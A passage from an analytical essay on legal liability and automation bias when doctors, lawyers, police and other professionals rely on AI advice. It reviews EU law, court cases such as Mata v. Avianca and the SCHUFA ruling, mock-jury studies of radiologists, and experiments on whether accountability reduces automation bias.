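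The exemption makes sense if clinicians review the reasons for the software's advice, but the sepsis simulation described earlier gives some cause to doubt that they do. When the FDA exempts a program because a doctor can check it, the doctor becomes a more important safeguard, whether or not her hospital gives her time to check. The exemption determines whether the software is a regulated device, but not who is liable if she misses a mistake.

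### When human oversight is only a formality

EU law does more to address the possibility that a person is in charge in name only. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, an organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

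These duties have been postponed. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, they will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, which include many medical devices.

The duties are sensible, but the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias may not prevent it. Article 26's requirement that overseers have real authority may do more good, especially if regulators take this to include enough time to disagree with the system. The AI Act does not give an injured patient compensation, but a breach of it could support the patient's claim under the new Product Liability Directive. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that under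 the directive a product can be defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score, but it gave her only a general explanation and treated the details as a trade secret. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it had made no such decision, because it only produced a score and the lender decided whether to lend.

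The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the law could have left the applicant without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her the explanation required for automated decisions, and the lender might not have known how the score worked.

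This reasoning could matter outside banking. If radiologists signed off on almost all of a detector's results without looking at the scans, a patient might argue that the detector had made the decision. That argument would be harder to make if the radiologist read each scan and treated the result as one piece of evidence. But the ruling was about credit contracts, and medical cases may fall under different exceptions. It also concerns rights over personal data, such as the right to an explanation. It does not make the company that produced a score liable for every loss that follows, or excuse the person who relied on it.

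### Who answered for relying on wrong output?

Courts have said more about lawyers who relied on AI than about doctors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against an airline, and its answers included several fake court decisions. A colleague signed the filing that cited them without checking that they existed. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also found that the two had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the fake decisions after the court questioned them.

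In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, an English case from June 2025, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with the help of AI. The solicitor submitted documents with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The client accepted responsibility for the errors, but the court still referred the solicitor to his professional regulator because a lawyer cannot rely on a client to check the law.

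In both cases, the courts held the professional who passed on the false citations responsible, not the developer. Relying on someone else was a weak excuse because anyone with access to a legal database could have found the mistake in minutes. A radiologist who misses a faint bleed may have no comparable way to check. The courts were also enforcing lawyers' duties to the court, so nobody had to prove that the false citations had changed the outcome of a case. A patient who sues for negligence, however, must prove that he suffered harm.

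The police have followed wrong advice with more serious results. In January 2020, officers in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software matched his old driver's license photograph to an image from a shop's security camera. A security contractor had also picked his photograph out of a set the police showed her, but she had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. The police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

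He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000. It also agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based only on a facial recognition match, or put a match in a photo lineup without other evidence. The lineup rule addresses a mistake that requiring "human review" would not have prevented, because a person had reviewed the match. Her review added little independent evidence, since the software had already selected someone who looked like the thief. Similarly, a second radiologist who knows that the software has marked a scan could confirm a false alarm.

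All of these people followed wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice is less likely to lead to such a striking case, because an ignored warning is less visible than an invented citation or a wrongful arrest.

Phillips notes that English law has no body of cases applying negligence to medical AI, so doctors, hospitals and manufacturers do not yet know exactly what standard they must meet. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that few AI liability cases of any kind have reached the courts. Many disputes probably end in private settlements, and some patients may never learn that software was involved. Until judges have decided more cases, professional guidance may be unusually influential, because courts consider it when they set the standard of care.

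## How do mock jurors and medical experts judge the doctor?

Because courts have decided few cases about medical AI, researchers have asked members of the public to imagine they are jurors in such a case. The results partly contradict a prediction that three legal scholars made in 2019.

### The safest way to use AI

W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen considered eight scenarios in which a doctor receives advice from an AI system. They concluded that under current American law she would be liable only if she departed from standard care and injured the patient by doing so. Suppose an AI correctly recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. If the doctor gives the usual dose and the patient dies, she is not liable, because she followed standard care. If she gives another patient a high dose on the AI's advice and it harms him, she may be liable. A doctor who worries about lawsuits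 therefore has a reason to reject unusual advice, even from a system that is better than she is. According to Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, the scholars thought it safest to use AI "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". They regretted this, because patients would lose much of the benefit of AI.

They also expected the law to let doctors defend an unusual treatment by pointing to an AI's advice well before making doctors liable for rejecting such advice (quoted in HealthExec). In an interview with Medical Economics (2025), Gerke still thought it safest to use AI for confirmation, but accepted that jurors might come to see following its advice as the reasonable choice.

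### Four ways to judge a chemotherapy dose

The prediction assumes that jurors will judge a doctor by whether she followed standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) compares this assumption with three alternatives. Jurors might care only about whether she followed the AI's advice, care about both, or leave the decision to her discretion. The table shows how reasonable jurors should find her decision under each assumption.

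| What jurors care about | AI advises standard care, she accepts | AI advises standard care, she rejects | AI advises unusual care, she accepts | AI advises unusual care, she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the AI | High | Low | High | Low |
| Following standard care | High | Low | Low | High |
| Both | Highest | Lowest | In between | In between |
| Neither (her discretion) | Same | Same | Same | Same |

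In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The results fitted the third view best.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included Germany because its courts have no lay jury in malpractice cases and rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts. The physicians imagined that they were the expert, while the other participants imagined that they were jurors. The German adults helped the researchers tell whether the physicians differed from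 the Americans because they were physicians or because they were German.

Each participant read one of the four versions. In all of them, the dose the doctor chose harmed the patient, who sued. Participants learned that nobody disputed the cause of the harm, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests that the doctor is less likely to be liable.

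| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, accepted | Usual | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Usual dose, rejected | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | Usual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

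(The article gives the physicians' rating for accepting the unusual dose as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

When the AI recommended the usual dose, all the groups thought it was more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. Tobia and colleagues point out that when the patient was harmed, a doctor who accepted the advice had followed wrong advice, while one who rejected it had rejected correct advice. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the doctor's choice made little difference to how reasonable participants in the later study judged her decision, though participants in 2020 had slightly preferred accepting the advice.

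A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give the usual dose both overrules the AI and departs from standard care, and either might count against her. We can separate the two effects by comparing cases in which the patient received the same dose. In 2023, Americans rated either dose, usual or unusual, 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended it. Giving the usual dose added 0.29 points, whether or not the AI agreed. In 2020, the AI's agreement added 1.22 points and giving the usual dose added 0.68. In both years, the two effects simply added together, and the AI's agreement counted for more than standard care. The doctor's choice therefore mattered less when the AI's advice was unusual, because she could not follow both the AI and standard care.

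These comparisons are evidence against the order that Price, Gerke and Cohen expected. The AI's agreement already helped a doctor who gave an unusual dose, but its disagreement did just as much harm to a doctor who gave the usual dose.

The German physicians' ratings are harder to interpret. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that these physicians also cared about both following the AI and giving the usual dose. But the physicians rated accepting the AI's advice almost identically whether the dose was usual or unusual, and the statistical interaction this conclusion predicts was not significant. Their ratings fit about equally well with the view that only following the AI matters. With roughly 60 physicians per version, the study could easily have missed an effect of standard care. German adults gave more weight to the usual dose than to the AI's agreement.

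The finding that it makes no difference whether a doctor accepts or rejects unusual advice is also weaker than it sounds. Tacconelli and colleagues used a test that counts two average ratings as equivalent if they differ by less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the lay participants. But Americans preferred accepting the usual dose to rejecting it by 0.71 points, a smaller difference that the researchers treat as important. By the same test, the German adults' ratings of accepting and rejecting the usual dose would also count as equivalent, although they differed highly significantly. Among the physicians, the data are compatible with a preference of up to about 0.67 points for accepting unusual advice.

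Americans still rated accepting the usual dose higher than rejecting it in 2023, but the gap was 0.71 points, compared with 1.90 in 2020. The two studies recruited participants through different companies, so we can't tell whether opinions changed. Participants rated most decisions above the midpoint of the scale, including some that might lose a lawsuit, so the ratings show which decisions seem worse but not how often a doctor would be found liable.

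### When the software saw the bleed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked for a verdict instead. Their 2025 study in *NEJM AI* described a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and was being sued. The 1,334 American participants decided whether he had met his duty of care. Some read a version with no AI. In the others, an AI system had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned how often the system made mistakes. The table shows how many sided with the patient, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

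| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed the abnormality, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the abnormality, but 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the share was only about 6 points lower than with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The results for cancer were similar. Rejecting correct advice therefore hurt the radiologist's defense, but it hardly helped if the AI had made the same mistake.

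The first result is reasonable, because ignoring a warning is a good reason to judge the radiologist more harshly, though the strength of that reason depends on how often the warnings are false. The second result is more puzzling. If software that finds most bleeds missed this one, the bleed was probably faint, and a careful radiologist might have missed it too. A find is weaker evidence about how visible the bleed was, because the software finds most bleeds anyway. If the participants had treated the AI's result only as evidence of visibility, a miss would therefore have influenced them more than a find. In fact, they were influenced more by a find.

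Bernstein suggests an explanation in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025): people often think of AI as magic and expect it to get everything right, so they may blame a doctor who disagrees with it. But mock jurors who thought AI was nearly perfect should have been especially forgiving when even the AI missed the bleed, and they were not. They may have thought that reading the scan was the radiologist's job, whatever the software did.

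Hindsight probably contributes too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors find it hard to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it. If an AI marked the abnormality, it had already been pointed out before the trial. Jurors can also easily imagine how the radiologist could have avoided the mistake, since he only had to agree with the AI.

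Sharing the AI's error made little difference to how participants judged the radiologist, whereas following selfish advice reduced a person's punishment by about a fifth in the experiment by Leib and colleagues described earlier. In that experiment, people knew that the decision-maker had received the advice before choosing. An AI that agrees with a radiologist may not have influenced him, so participants had less reason to see its result as an excuse. The radiology study is therefore a better guide to how people judge a shared mistake than to how they judge someone whom an AI misled.

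### What error rates tell a jury

Knowing the AI's error rates made participants more sympathetic to the radiologist, at least in the bleed case. When they knew that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, not significantly different from the share without AI. When the AI had missed the bleed and participants knew that only 1% of its all-clears were wrong, the share fell from 50% to 34%. The effects in the cancer case were much smaller and, with about 136 people per group, could easily have been due to chance. The researchers thought participants might have judged the cancer case differently because of the disease or the severity of the outcome.

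The researchers suggest, according to AuntMinnie, that reminding people that AI is imperfect may make them more tolerant of a radiologist's imperfection. This explanation fits the 50% rate but is less convincing for the 1% rate, which makes the AI look very good. Participants may instead have thought that if such a reliable system missed the bleed, anyone could have.

A radiologist's lawyer will therefore want the jury to hear these rates, but they do not always justify the sympathy they produce. If half of a system's flags are right, a flagged patient has a 50% chance of a bleed before anyone reads the scan. Suppose the radiologist from the earlier example, who finds 85% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of healthy scans, then reads it and sees nothing. If her errors are independent of the software's, the chance of a bleed is still about 14%, far above the 2% at which a repeat scan was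 worthwhile. An expert for the patient could tell the jury that a doctor should act on a warning that has even odds of being right.

The 1% rate can also mislead jurors who don't know how common bleeds are. If only 1% of scans show a bleed, software that clears every scan without analyzing it will be wrong on just 1% of its all-clears. Jurors would need to know how common bleeds are to judge whether the rate is impressive.

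Lawyers also need an error rate that is accurate for the hospital in question. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone independently evaluated it. Researchers who later tested it found that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms and that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Before that evaluation, a doctor sued for ignoring an alert could have said that most alerts seemed wrong, but she would have had no figure to show the jury.

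### Reading the scan twice

In another study, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether how the radiologist worked affects the verdict. The patient had suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* In one version, the radiologist read the CT scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it, and reported no bleed. In the other, he read it first without the AI's result and then with it, and found no bleed either time. AJMC (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient in the first version and 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second.

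In both versions, the radiologist rejected the AI's correct advice and the patient suffered the same injury. Yet reading the scan twice reduced the share of participants who sided with the patient by almost as much as telling people about false alarms did in the earlier study. Participants may have thought that a doctor who looked twice was more careful. They may also have been impressed that he formed his own opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the same version included both the extra reading and the independent opinion.

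The result gives hospitals a reason to show radiologists the AI's output only after they have read the scan. This may make radiologists less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes, but it may also make them less open to correct advice, and the second reading takes extra time. A radiologist who reads a scan twice could therefore be safer from a lawsuit even if he misses just as many bleeds. Jurors would also have to take his word that he really reread the scan, unless the hospital's system recorded how long he spent on the second reading.

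*Augmentation or erosion?* relays a simpler recommendation, that clinicians should write down why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice and give a reason other than the fact that the AI gave it. A note such as "flagged area is an old calcium deposit, unchanged since last year" would show that the radiologist had considered the warning. No experiment described here has tested whether jurors would judge her more favorably for writing one.

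### Tests ordered to avoid a lawsuit

If jurors punish doctors for ignoring an AI that turns out to be right, doctors have an incentive to act on every warning. This could lead to more defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The worked example with 1,000 scans and 50 bleeds shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose every missed bleed led to a trial decided by one person who judged like the average participant in the 2025 study. A radiologist with no software would miss between seven and eight bleeds and lose about 4.2 cases. If she had the software but ignored its flags, she would miss the same bleeds but lose about 5.3 cases, because the software would have flagged most of them. If she ordered a repeat scan whenever the software flagged a bleed she couldn't see, she would lose only about 0.4.

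To get this protection, the radiologist has to order about 90 repeat scans of healthy patients. In the earlier example, where missing a bleed was 50 times as bad as an unneeded scan, ordering them was the right decision for patients too, so fear of a lawsuit would push the radiologist toward good care.

The problem arises when a test is no longer worthwhile for the patient. In the earlier example, this happened once a second radiologist had also seen nothing. The chance of a bleed was then only about 1.2%, so doctors would have to scan more than 80 such patients to find one. The first radiologist might still order the repeat scan, because she may be sued if she turns out to be wrong, and she neither pays for the scan nor receives the radiation. Stored AI findings add to the pressure. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep the findings permanently with the images, where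 a patient's lawyer could find them years later. It also cites a survey in which over 52% of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

Doctors outside radiology have similar worries. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a set of interviews about psychiatry, participants were wary of the legal risk if their assessment differed from an AI's. One described a tool that flags a patient as a suicide risk before the doctor has talked to him. A doctor who acts defensively on such a flag could keep a patient in hospital unnecessarily, which is a more serious harm than an extra scan.

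These are reasons to expect more defensive medicine, but nobody seems to have measured whether AI increases it. *Augmentation or erosion?* classifies the idea that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis. The increase may not happen, because doctors may not know how jurors think or may be too busy to order extra tests. Some will follow the older legal advice to stick to standard care, which would lead them to ignore unusual recommendations.

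Even a doctor who cares only about avoiding lawsuits should reject the AI's advice when she is confident it is dangerous. Tobia and colleagues point out that her legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to suffer harm as well as on how jurors would judge her afterwards. In the bleed case, participants sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when the AI had been right and the doctor wrong, and 50% when both were wrong. If those figures applied to her decision, overruling the AI would lower her legal risk as long as it reduced the chance of harm by about a third or more.

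### From a survey to a courtroom

All of these participants read a short written case alone. Real jurors hear from witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another before reaching a verdict. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that their participants heard no opposing experts. Stremitzer calls their experiment "just one piece of the complex picture of tort liability" in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*.

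Expert witnesses would probably matter most in disputes about error rates. Participants in the radiology study saw a single error rate that nobody challenged, but in court the patient's expert would try to explain it away. Disclosing error rates may therefore help doctors less at trial than it did in the experiment.

Deliberation could increase the penalty for disagreeing with AI. In the bleed case, 72.9% of individuals sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from such people, a majority would initially favor the patient in about 92% of juries in the first case and 56% in the second. If juries tend to adopt the view most of their members started with, the difference in verdicts would be much larger than the difference between individuals. But one juror who has worked with unreliable software might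 persuade the rest to forgive the radiologist.

The samples also have weaknesses. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their 2,291 American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks, but courts can't screen out inattentive jurors this way. The German physicians worked at four academic hospitals and may have had less forensic experience than the experts whom courts appoint. The physicians were also more lenient than either group of lay people in all four versions of the case, so their leniency may have had more to do with sympathy for a fellow doctor than with AI.

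Opinions may also have changed since participants took part, as AI has become much more capable and familiar. Bernstein says in Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that public perceptions of AI are changing quickly. Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept an AI's advice would grow as its use became more common, because people's idea of what is reasonable depends partly on what they think is normal. The smaller effect in 2023 is only weak evidence against this prediction, because participants were recruited differently.

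Only a fraction of malpractice lawsuits reach a jury, and many more are settled. Jurors' attitudes can still affect settlements, because lawyers on both sides negotiate with a jury's probable decision in mind. These attitudes matter less in England, where a judge normally decides negligence claims without a jury. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a report from September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor in a patient's care. If any of these claims go to trial, a judge will hear the experts and have to give reasons for the decision, which no participant in these experiments had to do.

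## Does being held responsible make a person decide better?

Courts, employers and medical boards hold people responsible partly to make them more careful. A radiologist who knows she will have to answer for a missed bleed may look harder at a scan that the software left unmarked. Researchers have tested this idea in aviation, hiring and medicine, with mixed results.

The results vary partly because being held responsible can mean several things. *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) defines accountability by asking who must answer to whom, for what, under what rules and with what consequences. A doctor who is told that she is responsible for a diagnosis knows that she must answer for it, but not who will check it or what will happen if she is wrong.

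### Pilots who felt accountable

The idea that accountability might reduce automation bias goes back to aviation research in the 1990s. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found that people in a simulated cockpit were less likely to show the bias if they saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance.

The title implies that accountability caused the improvement, but a related experiment gives reason to doubt this. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues simulated automation failures for trained pilots in airline-style cockpits and held some of the pilots accountable for their performance. Being held accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

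Feeling accountable may have made these pilots check their instruments. But a conscientious pilot probably feels accountable and checks her instruments whatever anyone tells her, and a pilot who has just checked everything may be more likely to say she feels accountable. These pilots' reports were also not entirely reliable, since they tended to "remember" cues that had not been there.

Results were more encouraging in a later flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues (2000), as reported in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023). People checked the automation more and decided better when the researchers held them responsible for their overall performance or accuracy. According to a review by Lerner and a co-author (2003), such inconsistency is normal, and accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the circumstances.

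### Leaving the watching to the machine

People who share a task often feel less responsible for it and do less, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka investigated whether this also happens when people share a task with a machine. In one experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights, steering while watching several gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The students with the aid knew that it sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges never did.

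The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, 89 compared with 84 for students without it.

Afterwards, the students rated how far the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility". These ratings correlated at 0.44 with missed events and at 0.66 with wrong instructions followed. Diffusion of responsibility would predict this, but students who had relied heavily on the aid may just have been describing what they did.

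Skitka then tried several remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals, although both members knew they were responsible for monitoring. One member, the co-pilot, also had multiplication problems to do. Neither telling students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" with each one made a significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did help. Students who had this training followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce.

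Three more experiments suggest why a duty to verify had so little effect. When students saw the aid's advice and the gauge readings side by side, along with how reliable each was, they did not favor the aid. Skitka concludes that people who follow wrong advice usually haven't looked at the contrary evidence, rather than looked at it and dismissed it. If so, holding people responsible can prevent these errors only by making them look at that evidence.

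### "You are responsible for the selection decision"

Kupfer and colleagues tested whether being held responsible makes people decide better. Their 93 participants, most of them psychology students, imagined they worked in human resources and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, supposedly with the help of AI, but for each job it overrated two applicants and underrated one.

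Everyone read a description of the dashboard. The researchers also warned one group that similar systems make errors. They told another group that EU data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

Participants who learned that they were responsible didn't check significantly more than those who read only the description, and they chose no better. Those warned about errors checked more, opening an average of 15 pages of detailed information in the first task, compared with eight for those who read only the description. The warned participants also rated their own decisions more highly, although those decisions were no more accurate.

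The experiment could hardly have shown an improvement in accuracy, because every group already picked more than four of the five suitable applicants on average. It is also unclear how much more responsible participants felt after being told about their responsibility. They agreed more strongly than the other groups that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible under data protection law, but the other groups had read nothing about that law.

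Kupfer and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on earlier research in which people decided better when they were held responsible for how they decided, but not when they were held responsible for the outcome. This distinction is useful because people can't always control the outcome. A radiologist can control whether she scrolls through all the images but not whether a bleed is visible, so she wouldn't learn what to do differently from a threat to punish her for missed bleeds. But the distinction doesn't account for this result very well, because the participants expected to explain their reasoning, which is a form of responsibility for the process.

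### A reminder at the moment of disagreement

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports the most direct test with doctors. The researchers recruited 105 licensed physicians in China and excluded nine who failed attention checks. The remaining 96 each diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. For each case, they gave an initial diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2. They could revise their own diagnosis only if it differed from the model's.

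The four groups of 24 differed in what the researchers told them about responsibility. The last column of the table shows the gap between confidence and accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so a lower figure is better.

| What physicians were told | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| They are fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
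| Responsibility is shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| A reminder of their responsibility when they disagree with the AI | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no significant difference. They may have assumed this already, in which case the experiment shows only that repeating it doesn't help. They also weren't threatened with any real consequences. The groups were so small that the result is also compatible with an improvement of almost ten percentage points.

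Physicians who believed that responsibility was shared equally were less accurate than those told nothing, but this could be due to chance. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy, however, was clearly larger. This is a reason for caution about relieving doctors by treating the computer as partly responsible, as Snapper proposed.

The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with no reminder. Liu and Wu suggest that such reminders may reduce automation bias, but their published results can't show this because they don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right or separate the cases in which it was right from those in which it was wrong. Physicians who received reminders changed their diagnoses in response to the AI more often than those who didn't, so they may have improved by accepting more correct advice rather than by catching more errors.

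But greater willingness to accept advice can't easily explain the whole pattern. The physicians with equal responsibility changed their diagnoses about as often as those who received reminders, presumably after seeing the same advice, but ended up 22 points less accurate. Either the reminded physicians were better at telling when to change, or the groups differed by chance before they saw any advice. The groups' initial accuracy did not differ significantly, but a test with only 24 physicians per group could miss a sizable difference. Liu and Wu recorded each physician's diagnosis before and after the advice, so they could find out which explanation is right by counting the harmful switches and harmful refusals in each group.

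A more basic problem is that the reminder may have worked for reasons other than responsibility. The published article describes the responsibility arrangement as the only difference between the groups. But according to the trial's protocol, also called *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, physicians in this group also saw how confident the AI was, and the reminder included an instruction to verify the information. Either could have improved their diagnoses. In the trial described earlier that gave physicians traffic-light ratings of ChatGPT's advice, accuracy rose without any mention of responsibility.

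The results on confidence are also less impressive than they look, because Liu and Wu seem to have compared average confidence with average accuracy. By that measure, a physician who is 70% confident in every diagnosis and gets seven out of ten right has a perfect score, even if she has no idea which three are wrong. The gap of 0.040 can hardly be an average of the gaps in individual cases, because the physicians would have had to be almost certain of their right answers and almost certain that their wrong answers were wrong.

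The physicians probably tended to be too confident. If so, the figures imply an average confidence of about 74% for those told nothing, 76% for those who received reminders and 88% for those with equal responsibility. Improved accuracy would then explain almost all of the reminders' effect on the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the narrower gap isn't a separate benefit.

The trial has other weaknesses. The physicians knew what they had been told about responsibility and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Liu and Wu did not measure felt responsibility, and they acknowledge that diffusion of responsibility is only a possible explanation. They entered the trial in a clinical trial registry only after running it. They write in the article that they had preregistered their plans elsewhere before collecting data, but in the protocol they write only that they did so before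 the formal analysis. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias to be low but advised readers to assess the claims carefully. The article also states that the platform used simple randomization, but this would split 96 people into four groups of exactly 24 only about once in 900 attempts, so the platform probably balanced the groups in some way.

Even if the reminder works, it can't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, since it appears only when they disagree. Doctors may also get used to it, as Liu and Wu point out. In the earlier example, the radiologist and the software disagreed on 144 of 1,000 scans, and she might well stop reading the reminder long before the 144th.

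### When only one option is left

Software can also prevent mistakes by limiting what a person can choose. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects how responsible people feel. Their 274 participants watched ten videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble, for example because of bad weather. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system left all six actions available for some participants, but for others it blocked all but four, two or one. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash.

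Participants with only one available action made the right decision more often than the others, and did so faster. They also felt less responsible for the crash and less able to have prevented it. Those with two actions were no more accurate than those with four or six, and felt about as responsible. The AI had blocked the least suitable actions first, so it probably removed mistakes that few people would have made and left the most tempting one. That would explain why participants with two actions did no better, even though a guess between two is more likely to be right than a guess among six.

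Although participants felt less responsible, their ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar whatever the number of actions. The article reports a significant difference in ratings of the AI's responsibility, but its abstract says there was none. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, had warned that accountability could erode if computers weaken their users' sense of moral agency. The drone experiment is consistent with this worry, although it measured only what people felt.

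The experiment also shows that people's feelings of responsibility can be a poor guide to whether they were at fault. No available action could have saved the drone in the last round, yet participants who had a choice felt more responsible for the crash than those who had only one action. Some of them may have been thinking of earlier crashes that were their fault. Participants with only one action had made fewer mistakes, which may partly explain why they felt less responsible.

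Safety and meaningful choice conflict, at least when the AI is very reliable. Suppose a person chooses correctly 70% of the time and the AI 95% of the time. Offering her only the AI's choice would prevent many crashes, but in the 5% of cases where the AI is wrong, she could only approve the wrong action or reject it. In the experiment, rejecting did not solve the drone's problem, and participants rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions. It would be unreasonable to blame her for approving the only action she was offered.

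Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can remove bad options as long as they leave a meaningful choice. They recognize the risk that a company will instead offer a "pseudo-choice", such as one good option and one that is plainly unsuitable. If two options are enough to make people feel responsible, a pseudo-choice could lead an overseer to blame herself for accidents she had no real chance to prevent. The company could then blame her too, without having made the drones any safer.

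The participants were not trained drone operators, nothing real was at stake, and the AI never blocked the correct action when one existed. A radiologist can also reject the advice she receives, but if she has no time to check it, she is not much better off than the people who had only one option.

### Expecting blame either way

Outside experiments, doctors already know that someone may hold them responsible. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, the psychiatry study mentioned earlier, reports interviews with 42 American psychiatrists and family doctors about imaginary AI tools. They disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. One psychiatrist thought that a doctor who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient killed himself, because the doctor was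 supposed to oversee the machine. The family doctor who discussed a tool that flags suicide risk worried about a doctor overruling a correct flag.

If doctors expect blame for both errors, they can't use the prospect of blame alone to decide whether to follow a particular recommendation. Expecting blame might make them examine the patient more carefully, which would help them avoid both errors, but it might also lead them to choose whatever is easiest to defend. The mock juries described earlier suggest that this will often mean acting on the AI's warning, even when the doctor has good reason to think it is false.

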